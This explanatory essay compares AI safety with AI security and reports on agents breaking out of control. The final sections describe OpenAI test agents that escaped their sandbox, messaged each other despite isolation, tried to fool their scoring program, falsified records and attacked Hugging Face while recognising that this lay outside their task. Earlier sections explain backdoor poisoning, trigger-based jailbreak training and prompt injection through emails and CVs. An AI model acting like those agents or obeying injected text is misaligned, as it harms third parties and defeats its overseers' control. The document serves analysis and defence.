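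The training data mixed harmless instructions, harmful requests that the model should refuse, and harmful requests followed by a trigger, which the model should obey. After training, the model refused harmful requests unless the trigger followed them, and it performed about as well as before on standard benchmarks. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the total, since its success rate barely changed when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

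The researchers found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public service without access to its weights. Protecting the weights is therefore not enough if customers can train the model as they like. Someone who only wanted a compliant model would have an easier task, because the researchers also had to keep the model refusing when the trigger was absent.

### Poison in the training data

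An attacker can also act before the model exists, by planting text that its developer will later collect from the web. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker needed a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because developers train them on more text.

Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, in four sizes. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained ordinary text followed by a trigger and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100.

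The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. The table compares 250 of them with the number an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the standard training data for each model size.

| Parameters in the model | Tokens of training data | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
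| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

For the largest model, the old assumption overstated the attacker's work by a factor of about 600. More data also gives an attacker more places to plant documents, so Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow. They tested no models close to the size of a frontier model.

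A model with a backdoor may behave normally on every prompt a tester chooses, yet fail almost every time for someone who knows the trigger. Average-case testing is therefore close to useless against backdoors unless the tester can guess what to look for.

The implanted behaviour was narrow, though. A model that prints gibberish on command is a nuisance, and the researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. In a second experiment, a model switched from English to German. The researchers produced a model that complied with harmful requests by poisoning the later stage of training, where an attacker would have to corrupt a smaller, more controlled dataset, perhaps by infiltrating a contractor. Nobody knows whether more complicated behaviour, such as sabotage by an AI agent, would need more documents.

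Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in web data would survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor that made the model switch languages. Defenders also have an advantage against poisoning that they lack against jailbreaks, because the attacker has to act first and the developer can then search the data and examine the finished model. The experiments show that an attacker needs surprisingly little text to plant a simple backdoor, but they do not show that anyone could plant a dangerous one in a commercial model this way.

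### Models that anyone may alter

Some developers publish their models' weights, so outsiders can strip the safeguards from these *open-weight* models without stealing anything. If that alone made a model unsafe, every open-weight model would be unsafe, which is hard to believe of a small translation model or the Go program KataGo. Anyone can train a copy of KataGo to play badly, but that only makes the copy worse at Go.

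Defenders of the claim usually reply that it applies only above a *capability threshold*. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a developer can show either that a system lacks dangerous abilities or that it is safe despite having them. An open-weight model can qualify as safe in the first way without any protection for its weights. RAND similarly leaves published models out of its scheme and advises developers to consider before release whether the risks justify controlling access.

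But the developer has to judge what the model could do after an attacker has modified it. Further training might bring out abilities that the released version seems to lack, and new tools might add others. If the developer judges wrongly, it can stop offering the model but cannot recall the copies that others already have.

A developer might instead make the safeguards *tamper-resistant*, so that removing them takes a great deal of further training. This would be enough if restoring the dangerous ability took an attacker more resources than getting it elsewhere, for instance by training another model. That standard is still hard to meet, because an attacker with the weights can try as often as he likes in private, and the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Souly and colleagues easily installed a backdoor in Llama, which suggests that ordinary safety training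 falls far short of that standard.

The value of securing closed models depends on how far open models lag behind them. Suppose an open model matches a dangerous closed model after L months. Guarding the closed model then delays general access to its abilities by at most L months. If society needs D months to prepare for those abilities, the delay is long enough only when D is less than L.

| Months needed to prepare | Open models lag by 3 months | Open models lag by 12 months |
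|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ready 1 month early | Ready 10 months early |
| 6 | Exposed for 3 months | Ready 6 months early |
| 24 | Exposed for 21 months | Exposed for 12 months |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the lag matters so much to people who rely on *resilience in society*, meaning defences against the harm itself. Defenders with early access to a closed model can use it to find and repair software flaws before criminals have a model as good. Preparing for a new disease probably takes longer, since people have to make and distribute medicines as well as design them. Anthropic says it will recommend policies for early detection and response if its models come close to enabling new biological weapons.

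Some control over a model remains possible after its weights are published. The US telecommunications agency NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal requests to take them down have more effect. It also notes that published weights can benefit security, because a hospital or bank that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send confidential data to the developer, although this independence also makes misuse harder to monitor.

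Some models do little harm whoever holds them, so the strict version of the claim about custody is false. For a model that is dangerous without its safeguards, publishing the weights has much the same effect as letting every thief steal them. Its safety then depends on tamper resistance, which ordinary models lack, and on defences outside the model.

### Protecting the company and protecting the product

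A company could meet SL5 and still sell an assistant that obeys malicious instructions on a web page. RAND says its scheme covers only the theft and copying of weights. It leaves out poisoned data, the misuse of ordinary access, and most prompt injection. If officials and funders come to think of AI security mainly as keeping models from rival states, they may neglect weaknesses in the products that hospitals and banks already use. Guards and isolated networks don't fix those weaknesses, which may require retraining the model or restricting what it can do.

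Gary McGraw, a specialist in machine learning security, told Fortune (2026) that current benchmarks tend to measure how well AI systems perform security tasks rather than how secure the systems are. A model that is good at finding flaws in other people's software could score highly on such a benchmark and still be easy to manipulate.

This is a good objection to treating RAND's levels as a measure of AI security in general, but a developer of dangerous models still has to protect its weights as well as secure its products. For a company that builds a product on a published model, theft of the weights hardly matters, and nearly all the work is in securing the product.

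Secrecy is a more direct problem, because outsiders often find faults that a company has missed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that outside researchers often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes rules on access to frontier models as fragmented, with each laboratory making its own arrangements for different groups. Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers. That is a sound reason, but the omissions leave the public relying on the company's account of its own defences.

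Part of this conflict is avoidable. An evaluator can test a model through an interface that doesn't allow copying, and an auditor can check a company's security without access to the weights. Reporting a jailbreak requires even less access. Wider access still carries some risk, and RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether a company must limit authorised access to the weights to a few dozen people. But a company that kept out all outside reviewers to reduce that risk would also lose people who might tell it that its security doesn't work.

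## How researchers and governments separate safety from security, from 2024

Officials who tell a company to make its AI secure could mean that it should guard the weights, make its chatbot hard to trick, or stop its models from helping terrorists. The meaning they choose affects which faults testers look for and have the budget to find. Researchers have tried to define security by separating it from safety, but they disagree about where to draw the line. Some go by intent, putting accidents under safety and attacks under security. Some go by what needs protection, using safety for protecting the world and security for protecting the AI system. Others use safety as the wider term, covering deliberate misuse as well as accidents.

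### Accidents and attacks

Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent. They say a security problem requires a valuable asset (such as a model's weights), an adversary who wants it, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. Safety problems can arise without an adversary. For example, a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data can harm a patient who trusts it, though nobody intended harm.

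Lin and colleagues call safety and security distinct but interdependent, because a failure in one can cause a failure in the other. A hijacked car can crash, and a model that accepts user input too readily has a safety flaw that attackers can exploit to extract confidential data. A patch for one harmful behaviour may also open a new route for attackers. Lin and colleagues conclude that neither property can make up for a lack of the other.

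Because a safety flaw can create a security vulnerability, developers have another reason to work on safety and security together instead of putting security first.

### The world and the system

Qi and colleagues distinguish safety, which protects the world from the system, from security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. Security specialists traditionally divide their job into *confidentiality*, *integrity* and *availability*. Extracting private records from a language model's training data breaches confidentiality, a jailbreak breaches the integrity of the model's safeguards, and a flood of requests designed to use up computing power attacks availability. None of these attacks has to hurt anyone outside the system.

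Their framework also compares the threats each field considers, how it frames problems, and the laws and institutions that govern it. Safety researchers mostly estimate average-case failure rates, while security researchers prepare for the worst case and often discount a defence after one successful attack. Qi and colleagues think this can be too harsh, because safety training that a determined attacker can get round may still prevent a lot of accidental harm. They recommend judging such training separately against accidents and against attacks.

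They nevertheless say that safety often requires security, because attackers can disable the measures that keep a system safe. Where a failure would be catastrophic, they say that robust security *must* be in place to limit the harm even in the worst case.

Watermarking is one of their examples of a measure that is useful but insecure. Developers hide a signal in an AI system's output to identify it as machine-made. In theory, every watermarked text has an unmarked equivalent with the same meaning, so an attacker who knows enough about the system can remove the watermark. Watermarks still help people recognise AI-generated text that nobody has tried to disguise, but they won't stop determined forgers, even if legislators expect them to.

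### Safety as the wider term

The 2025 International AI Safety Report, as Lin and colleagues quote it, defines safety to include preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". It defines security more narrowly, as resilience to "technical interference" such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code.

Lin and colleagues trace the broad use of "safety" to early worries about superintelligence. People who feared that a powerful system might harm humanity used the word for protection from that system, whatever the cause of the harm. Lin and colleagues accept the broad term for public discussion, but think it now hides differences in the tools and expertise needed. Some security specialists instead treat AI safety as a branch of AI security.

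### One chatbot under three definitions

Suppose that a user tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice. The table applies each definition to that case and to some close relatives.

| What happens | Line drawn by intent | Line drawn by what is protected | Safety as the wider term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gets a dose wrong and an ordinary user falls ill | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| A user tricks it into giving dangerous advice that turns out to be useless | Security | Security | Safety, as attempted misuse |
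| The advice works, and somebody is hurt | Security failure that causes a safety failure | Security failure that causes a safety failure | Safety |
| A user gets dangerous advice simply by asking for it | Unclear | Safety | Safety |
| An employee publishes the weights by mistake | Not security, since nobody attacked | Security | Security |

When critics of jailbreak research call jailbreaks harmless, they are thinking of the kind of useless advice in the second row. Under the wider definition, this is still a safety incident, but a minor one.

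The definitions based on intent do not cover the case in the fourth row. The user means to cause harm, so the outcome is hardly "unintended", yet nobody has attacked the system. Lin and colleagues list preventing intentional misuse under security when they discuss chatbots, but their formal definition of security covers only attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Reading "unintended" as unintended by the *developer* would put this case under safety, but it would also put most attacks there, because developers rarely intend any harm.

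Intent is also hard to observe. Qi and colleagues mention people who send a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and cite the public failure of Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 as an example of the result. A bored teenager and a poisoner can type the same words and receive the same answer, and the developer has to make the same repair in both cases.

Asking what broke avoids this problem, because a jailbreak damages the safeguard whatever the user intended. This approach counts a harmful jailbreak as two failures, but that is reasonable when the developer must both repair a safeguard and answer to a victim.

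### Where the label matters

An engineer repairing the chatbot can ignore all this. The label matters to people whose money, duties or legal liability depend on it.

The US National Science Foundation's safety programme excluded research on adversaries, so it would not have funded work on the tricked chatbot. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded defences against attacks through a separate programme. Qi and colleagues also searched Meta's report on its Llama 2 models and found 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of them about the security of AI. The count is a crude measure, but it suggests that a report on safety can easily leave attackers out.

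Medical devices provide better evidence. US rules already required manufacturers to manage risk when the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Congress passed a law on device cybersecurity in 2022. Regulators found that they had to spell out the need to protect devices from foreseeable attacks, even though a duty to make a device safe should logically include it.

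Whether a failure is labelled a safety or a security problem may also affect who pays for the damage. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company could be liable if it released a model with no safeguards and someone was harmed. If the company had followed best practice and a user bypassed the safeguards, a court might decide that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. But best practice for resisting jailbreaks isn't settled, so it is hard to say when a company has done enough. Developers may therefore have an incentive to describe a predictable weakness as someone else's attack.

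Chinese and Russian each have a single word for safety and security, so negotiators who sign an agreement on "AI safety" may later disagree about whether it covers attackers. The distinction mattered in past cooperation on nuclear weapons, when the United States often found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, which could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. Qi and colleagues recommend naming both objectives in laws and agreements, which is easy to do and sensible whichever definition is right.

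### The American framework and two renamed institutes

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, a voluntary guide, lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. A safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A secure system maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability despite unauthorised access and use, and a resilient one withstands unexpected events or degrades gracefully. NIST refers developers to fields such as transport and healthcare for safety, and to its own cybersecurity guidance for security.

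The framework does not make security a condition of safety. The only characteristic it describes as a necessary condition of trustworthiness is being "valid and reliable", which roughly means doing the intended job correctly and consistently.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

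"Security" in the new name mostly means the security of the public. Qi and colleagues would call studying whether criminals could use a model to attack other people safety work, because it protects the world from the system. In 2024 they had described the institute's definitions as compatible with theirs. So although the renaming changed which harms took priority, it did not commit the government to the view that safety requires security.

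The US Commerce Department went further in June 2025, when it turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name without adding "security". The department said the centre would test for demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity and biosecurity risks, and check foreign AI systems for backdoors. Checking for backdoors concerns the security of the AI system itself, while biosecurity testing concerns what people might do with the system. Neither renaming placed any new duty on developers.

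### Harms without an attacker

Critics of the British change objected that an institute looking for hostile actors would neglect unintended harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, was deeply concerned that the new remit explicitly left out bias. A hiring system that rejects qualified women can do serious damage without an attacker. There was also no attacker when lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had invented, which Qi and colleagues give as an example of people relying too heavily on AI.

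Qi and colleagues describe a technical version of the same problem. An organisation preoccupied with strong attackers may reject a cheap precaution because a determined person could get round it, even if it would prevent many accidents. They also warn that an organisation preoccupied with accidents may overlook what a strong attacker could do.

Kyle replied that the institute's work would not change and that the new focus would protect citizens from people who wanted to use AI against them. A defender could add that a small institute has to choose its subjects, and that Britain has other regulators for discrimination and data protection. The institute's later work supports part of this defence. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million research programme on alignment, which deals with systems that might do harm without a human attacker.

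The objection is therefore right about bias but weaker about the loss of control over AI. The government explicitly excluded bias, and an institute with "safety" in its name and the same instructions would also have left it out. Whether other regulators cover bias depends on their having the staff and expertise to test AI systems, which the new name does not give them.

In 2024, a panel convened by the US National AI Advisory Committee debated the scope of NIST's safety institute. Some members worried that people were using the term "AI safety" too broadly. Others answered that the institute could not meet its safety objectives with a narrower scope.

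### Duties in European law

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these distinctions into legal duties. It requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also regulates the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having *systemic risk*. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of those models a way to show that they comply.

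| Source of the duty | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Resilience to errors and faults, and to outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the system's use, outputs or performance | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing, reduction of systemic risks, reports of serious incidents, and adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Since 2 August 2025 |
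| Code of practice, "Safety and Security" chapter | Safeguards that withstand attack, protection against theft, and a judgement that the remaining risks are acceptable | For developers that sign it |

An amending law postponed the dates for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems distinguish accidents from attacks. Robustness covers errors and faults, while cybersecurity covers attempts to subvert the system, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples. Developers must ensure that a high-risk system has adequate cybersecurity before putting it on the market. This has much the same effect on them as declaring insecure systems unsafe, though the Act never does so. The required level of cybersecurity depends on the circumstances and the risks, so the law does not demand resistance to every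 conceivable attack.

The code's chapter comes closer to treating security as a condition of safety. It classes trained refusals and filters as "safety mitigations", but requires them to withstand jailbreaks and further training meant to remove them. It classes protection from theft and unauthorised access as "security mitigations". Before releasing a model, a developer must judge that its systemic risks are acceptable, including those that would follow from theft. A developer could not honestly make that judgement about a dangerous model without considering theft.

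The security commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. Stealing such a model would give a thief little beyond what they could already download. The code thus applies the claim about custody only to models more capable than the public ones, and the commitment will cover fewer models whenever open models catch up.

Developers have to reconcile these rules with those of other governments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the term "systemic risks" for both the catastrophic risks in California's law and the systemic risks in the AI Act. The framework covers models that the company has released and, in some cases, the risk that models it uses internally might circumvent oversight. Customers might never use such an internal model, and human attackers might never target it.

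### Safety cases for training

In 2026 OpenAI extended this kind of assessment to model training. In its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its agents had broken into another company's systems in July. OpenAI responded by strengthening monitoring, which detects worrying behaviour; alignment, which makes such behaviour less likely; and security measures, which limit what a model can reach or affect.

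Security in this sense protects the world from the model, which is the reverse of what Qi and colleagues mean by the term. Their framework can still describe this case because it separates the choice of threat from what needs protection. The objective is safety, but the engineers have to assume an adversary, which may be the model they are training.

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Safety cases usually concern a system's deployment, as in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). OpenAI would require this documentation earlier, while the model is still being trained on the developer's own computers.

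The documentation would have to cover three kinds of protection. For alignment, developers would fix training tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the tests, and track whether models recognise when they are being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide it.

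For containment, developers would harden both the *sandbox*, the restricted environment in which a model runs, and the computers that host it. They would use partly trained versions of the model to search for ways out, and keep records of the model's actions that nobody could alter. For monitoring, a system would check for known kinds of misbehaviour and pause the run if staff did not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time.

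Other rules are meant to stop the document from becoming a formality. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes a "dissent report", in which a member of another team looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The training team must reply. Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would each have a veto. If someone found a new problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a security vulnerability, the company would start a plan for pausing all affected runs.

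That last provision makes security a condition of safety in practice. A newly discovered hole in the sandbox would undermine the case for continuing even if the model had behaved perfectly, just as a new software flaw can make an industrial plant's assessment obsolete. The safety case for a model too weak to escape or do harm would not need to rely on the sandbox.

The proposal covers reinforcement learning but not deployment, as The Indian Express points out. The people with vetoes work for the company that would bear the cost of stopping, although 卜 reports that auditors would get enough access to check the argument. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Zvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he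 did not know whether the plan would be enough, but that it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if fully implemented.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on security during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. OpenAI now believes frontier training should take place without live internet access. Alignment and system-wide controls matter more as models gain wider access during deployment, since a model cannot do useful work for customers from inside a sealed environment. The company had also learned from the July attack not to depend on sandboxes alone.

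Other companies have no obligation to do the same. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed common standards under which developers would show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed set levels of capability. The requirements for passing the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the models. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it became far more capable than people could understand.

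The proposal left open who would enforce the limits. Its measure of capability, based on how well a model predicts text, is also hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. A regulator could not yet use these figures to decide when a rival's model needs a safety case.

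## AI agents as targets and as attackers, from 2025

OpenAI proposed safety cases for training two months after its own *agents* had attacked another company. An agent is a model that can run programs and use other software as well as answer questions. Many earlier warnings about agents were instead that a stranger would turn an agent against its owner.

### One stream of text

Suppose an agent can read and answer its owner's email, and the owner asks it to deal with the morning's messages. The software around the model combines this request and the messages into a single piece of text for the model. One message, from a stranger, includes a sentence asking for the owner's latest contracts. If the model treats that sentence as part of its task, the agent will try to help by sending the stranger the contracts, even though nobody has altered the model's weights and the owner has asked for nothing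 harmful.

This is called prompt injection, a name that dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's software to approve him for interview.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases. On a badly built website, a visitor can type part of a database command into a box meant for ordinary text, and the database will run it. Programmers can prevent this with *parameterised queries*, which keep the visitor's text separate so that the database never treats it as a command. A language model can't separate instructions from other text in this way. Developers can label outside text, train the model to give priority to its instructions, or scan for attacks, but the model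 still predicts each token from everything before it, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks it very possible that developers will never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection.

That is a judgement about how present models work, not a proof. People have no such barrier either, yet a clerk who reads his employer's orders and a stranger's letters in the same language usually knows which to obey. A model might learn to do the same, and OpenAI's training against automated attackers seems to have helped.

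Even a low failure rate gives little protection when attackers can easily make many attempts. If planted text works once in 1,000 attempts and a criminal sends it to 100,000 people's agents, about 100 of them will follow it. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase the request in endless ways. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested, including several against prompt injection.

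### Why the usual objections fail

Prompt injection is the strongest case for the claim that safety requires security, because the objections that weaken the claim in other cases hardly apply. Narayanan and Kapoor compare an attack with what attackers could do anyway. Many jailbreaks look less serious by that comparison, since a search engine might give the same answer, but no search engine will give a criminal the contents of a particular person's mailbox. Vandenburgh points out that developers can block the attacker's access, but this doesn't help much when the agent's job is to read what strangers write.

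An agent's good intentions don't protect its owner, and they may even increase the risk, because an agent that is eager to help has more reason to act on a request. The victim is also the user, who has not tried to misuse the agent. With a jailbreak, the developer can at least say that the person who caused the harm had to make an effort to get past the safeguards.

The damage from prompt injection depends on what the agent can do. According to David C, prompt injection can be as bad as giving the attacker direct use of the agent's tools. An agent that reads public web pages and can only write a summary might therefore be safe enough even if it is easy to fool, but it would not be if it could also read private files and send them out.

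### Limiting what a confused agent can do

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a *confused deputy* is a program that is tricked into using its powers on behalf of someone with fewer powers. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in other programs, but David C doubts that they can fix it in a language model. He therefore recommends designing the surrounding system to limit the damage a tricked model can do.

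He favours a rule from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to read the owner's contracts, so an agent that has just read a stranger's message should not be able to read them either.

Software can apply such limits to the mail agent more or less strictly.

| What the agent may do after reading a stranger's message | The worst that planted text can cause | What the owner gives up |
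|---|---|---|
| Read all the mail and write to anyone | The stranger receives private mail | Nothing |
| Draft messages that the owner must approve | A hurried owner approves a harmful draft | Replies while the owner is away |
| Answer the stranger without seeing other mail | A foolish or embarrassing answer | Answers that draw on other messages |
| Summarise the message | A false summary | All replies |

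These limits work only if ordinary software enforces them, because an attacker could persuade a model to ignore instructions to respect them. The software checks which tool the agent is trying to use and whether the agent currently has permission, so the wording of the attack makes no difference. A developer may be able to show that a short program of this kind enforces the limits for every possible message, which nobody can do for the model. This is the deep security that Yudkowsky recommended, in which safety does not depend on assuming that the model will recognise an attack.

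Such a guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the truth of what it writes. A stranger who cannot obtain the contracts might still get the agent to tell its owner, falsely, that a meeting has moved. The guarantee also prevents the agent from doing some useful work. If an accountant writes to ask for last year's receipts, most owners would want the agent to send them, but the strict rule forbids it. The owner could put the accountant on a list of trusted people, but anyone who broke into the accountant's mailbox would then be trusted too.

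Researchers have begun to work out which designs suit which tasks. David C points developers to Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), from Google and ETH, as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. David C also points to a later paper by some of the same researchers that compares architectures for different situations.

This kind of fault tolerance refutes the claim that safety requires a model that resists every attack, because the model in the last row of the table can be as easy to fool as ever. But the software that withholds the agent's permissions must still resist attack. If a stranger could switch that software off, the agent would be as dangerous as before. Safety therefore still requires the system as a whole to be secure, even if the model is not, much as a mechanical limiter makes a centrifuge safe although its controller is open to sabotage.

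David C advises that a language model may be a poor fit for a system if no compromise between usefulness and damage makes the risk tolerable. He also recommends keeping detailed logs, since attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones may reveal them. He worries that companies will do none of this in time. Programmers had known about SQL injection since the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many unprotected websites already relied on databases.

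### The espionage campaign of 2025

Limits on what strangers can do don't protect against an attacker who is the one instructing the AI agent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious use of Claude, Anthropic's model, that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

According to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tricked Claude into acting as though it worked for a cybersecurity company that was testing its clients' defences. Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently. The targets were about 30 organisations around the world, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

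The deception exploited the difficulty of telling security testing from crime. Security companies break into their clients' systems much as criminals would, but with the clients' permission, which Claude has no way of checking. Anthropic could have avoided this failure by having Claude refuse all such work, but honest testers would then have lost its help.

This security failure supports the claim in its original form, because an attacker got round the safeguards Claude had gained in training and third parties were harmed. The figures come from Anthropic, which had reasons to show that its model was capable and its staff watchful. They also leave out how much the group could have done without Claude. A state can hire skilled people, so Claude may have mainly added speed and scale.

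### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own agents had carried out the intrusion.

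OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment, without the filters and instructions that restrain its public models, to find the limits of what the models could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

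According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Some may have been impossible, since not every flaw can be exploited. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved before.

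Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

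Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. However, they had read the paper describing the test and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they got the data. They then put much of their effort into finding a way to mislead the program. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring program, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions. On either account, their aim was a better score.

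The agents ran their own code on 41 of the server workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also downloaded four private code repositories, obtained production credentials, and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a connected group of computers. Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently related to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

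The two incidents resemble each other from the victim's side, but their causes differ.

| | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the break-in | A state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | Nobody; OpenAI wanted a measurement |
| What the agents were supposed to be doing | Testing clients' defences, according to the attackers' cover story | Exploiting flaws in test programs |
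| Who directed the attack | People, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work | The agents |
| Who faced the harm | About 30 organisations | Hugging Face, some users of other services, and OpenAI |
| What failed first | Safeguards against a deceptive user | Training and containment |

Better resistance to jailbreaks might have stopped the espionage, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, because no outsider was trying to get the agents to misbehave. The Hugging Face case shows that a system can be dangerous even when nobody is attacking it.

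### How good the evidence is

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack soon joined in, though a few refused. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the research to be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* also notes that some joined after acknowledging that the attack fell outside their brief.

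These findings rest on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Most were very long, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the records, though the investigators saw only small tests of this. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, and the investigators could not run the main model. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or verify its separate account.

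In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader criticised OpenAI, not the researchers, for the restrictive terms it had set. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates air crashes. An investigation like that would provide better evidence about why OpenAI's precautions failed. There is little doubt about the attack itself, since Hugging Face separately reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

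The incident's implications for ordinary use are less clear. OpenAI reports that in preliminary tests, the instructions and software of its public coding product reduced the agents' tendency to attack other infrastructure to less than 1% of its original level. It also reports that a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for, but they still suggest that the absence of safeguards mattered a great deal.

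### Ten weeks of warnings

Rohin Shah had hoped that smaller accidents would alert developers before a disaster. OpenAI had such accidents, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several of them or failed to act.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | In training, an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet for a missing file and failed | OpenAI describes no response at the time |
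| 26 May | Agents reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in ExploitGym | Staff traced the cause and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared service, and staff found that they had gained administrator access to it | Staff took the service offline and closed the known holes; tests resumed on 7 July |
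| 8–13 July | Agents found another way out and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them with the attack |

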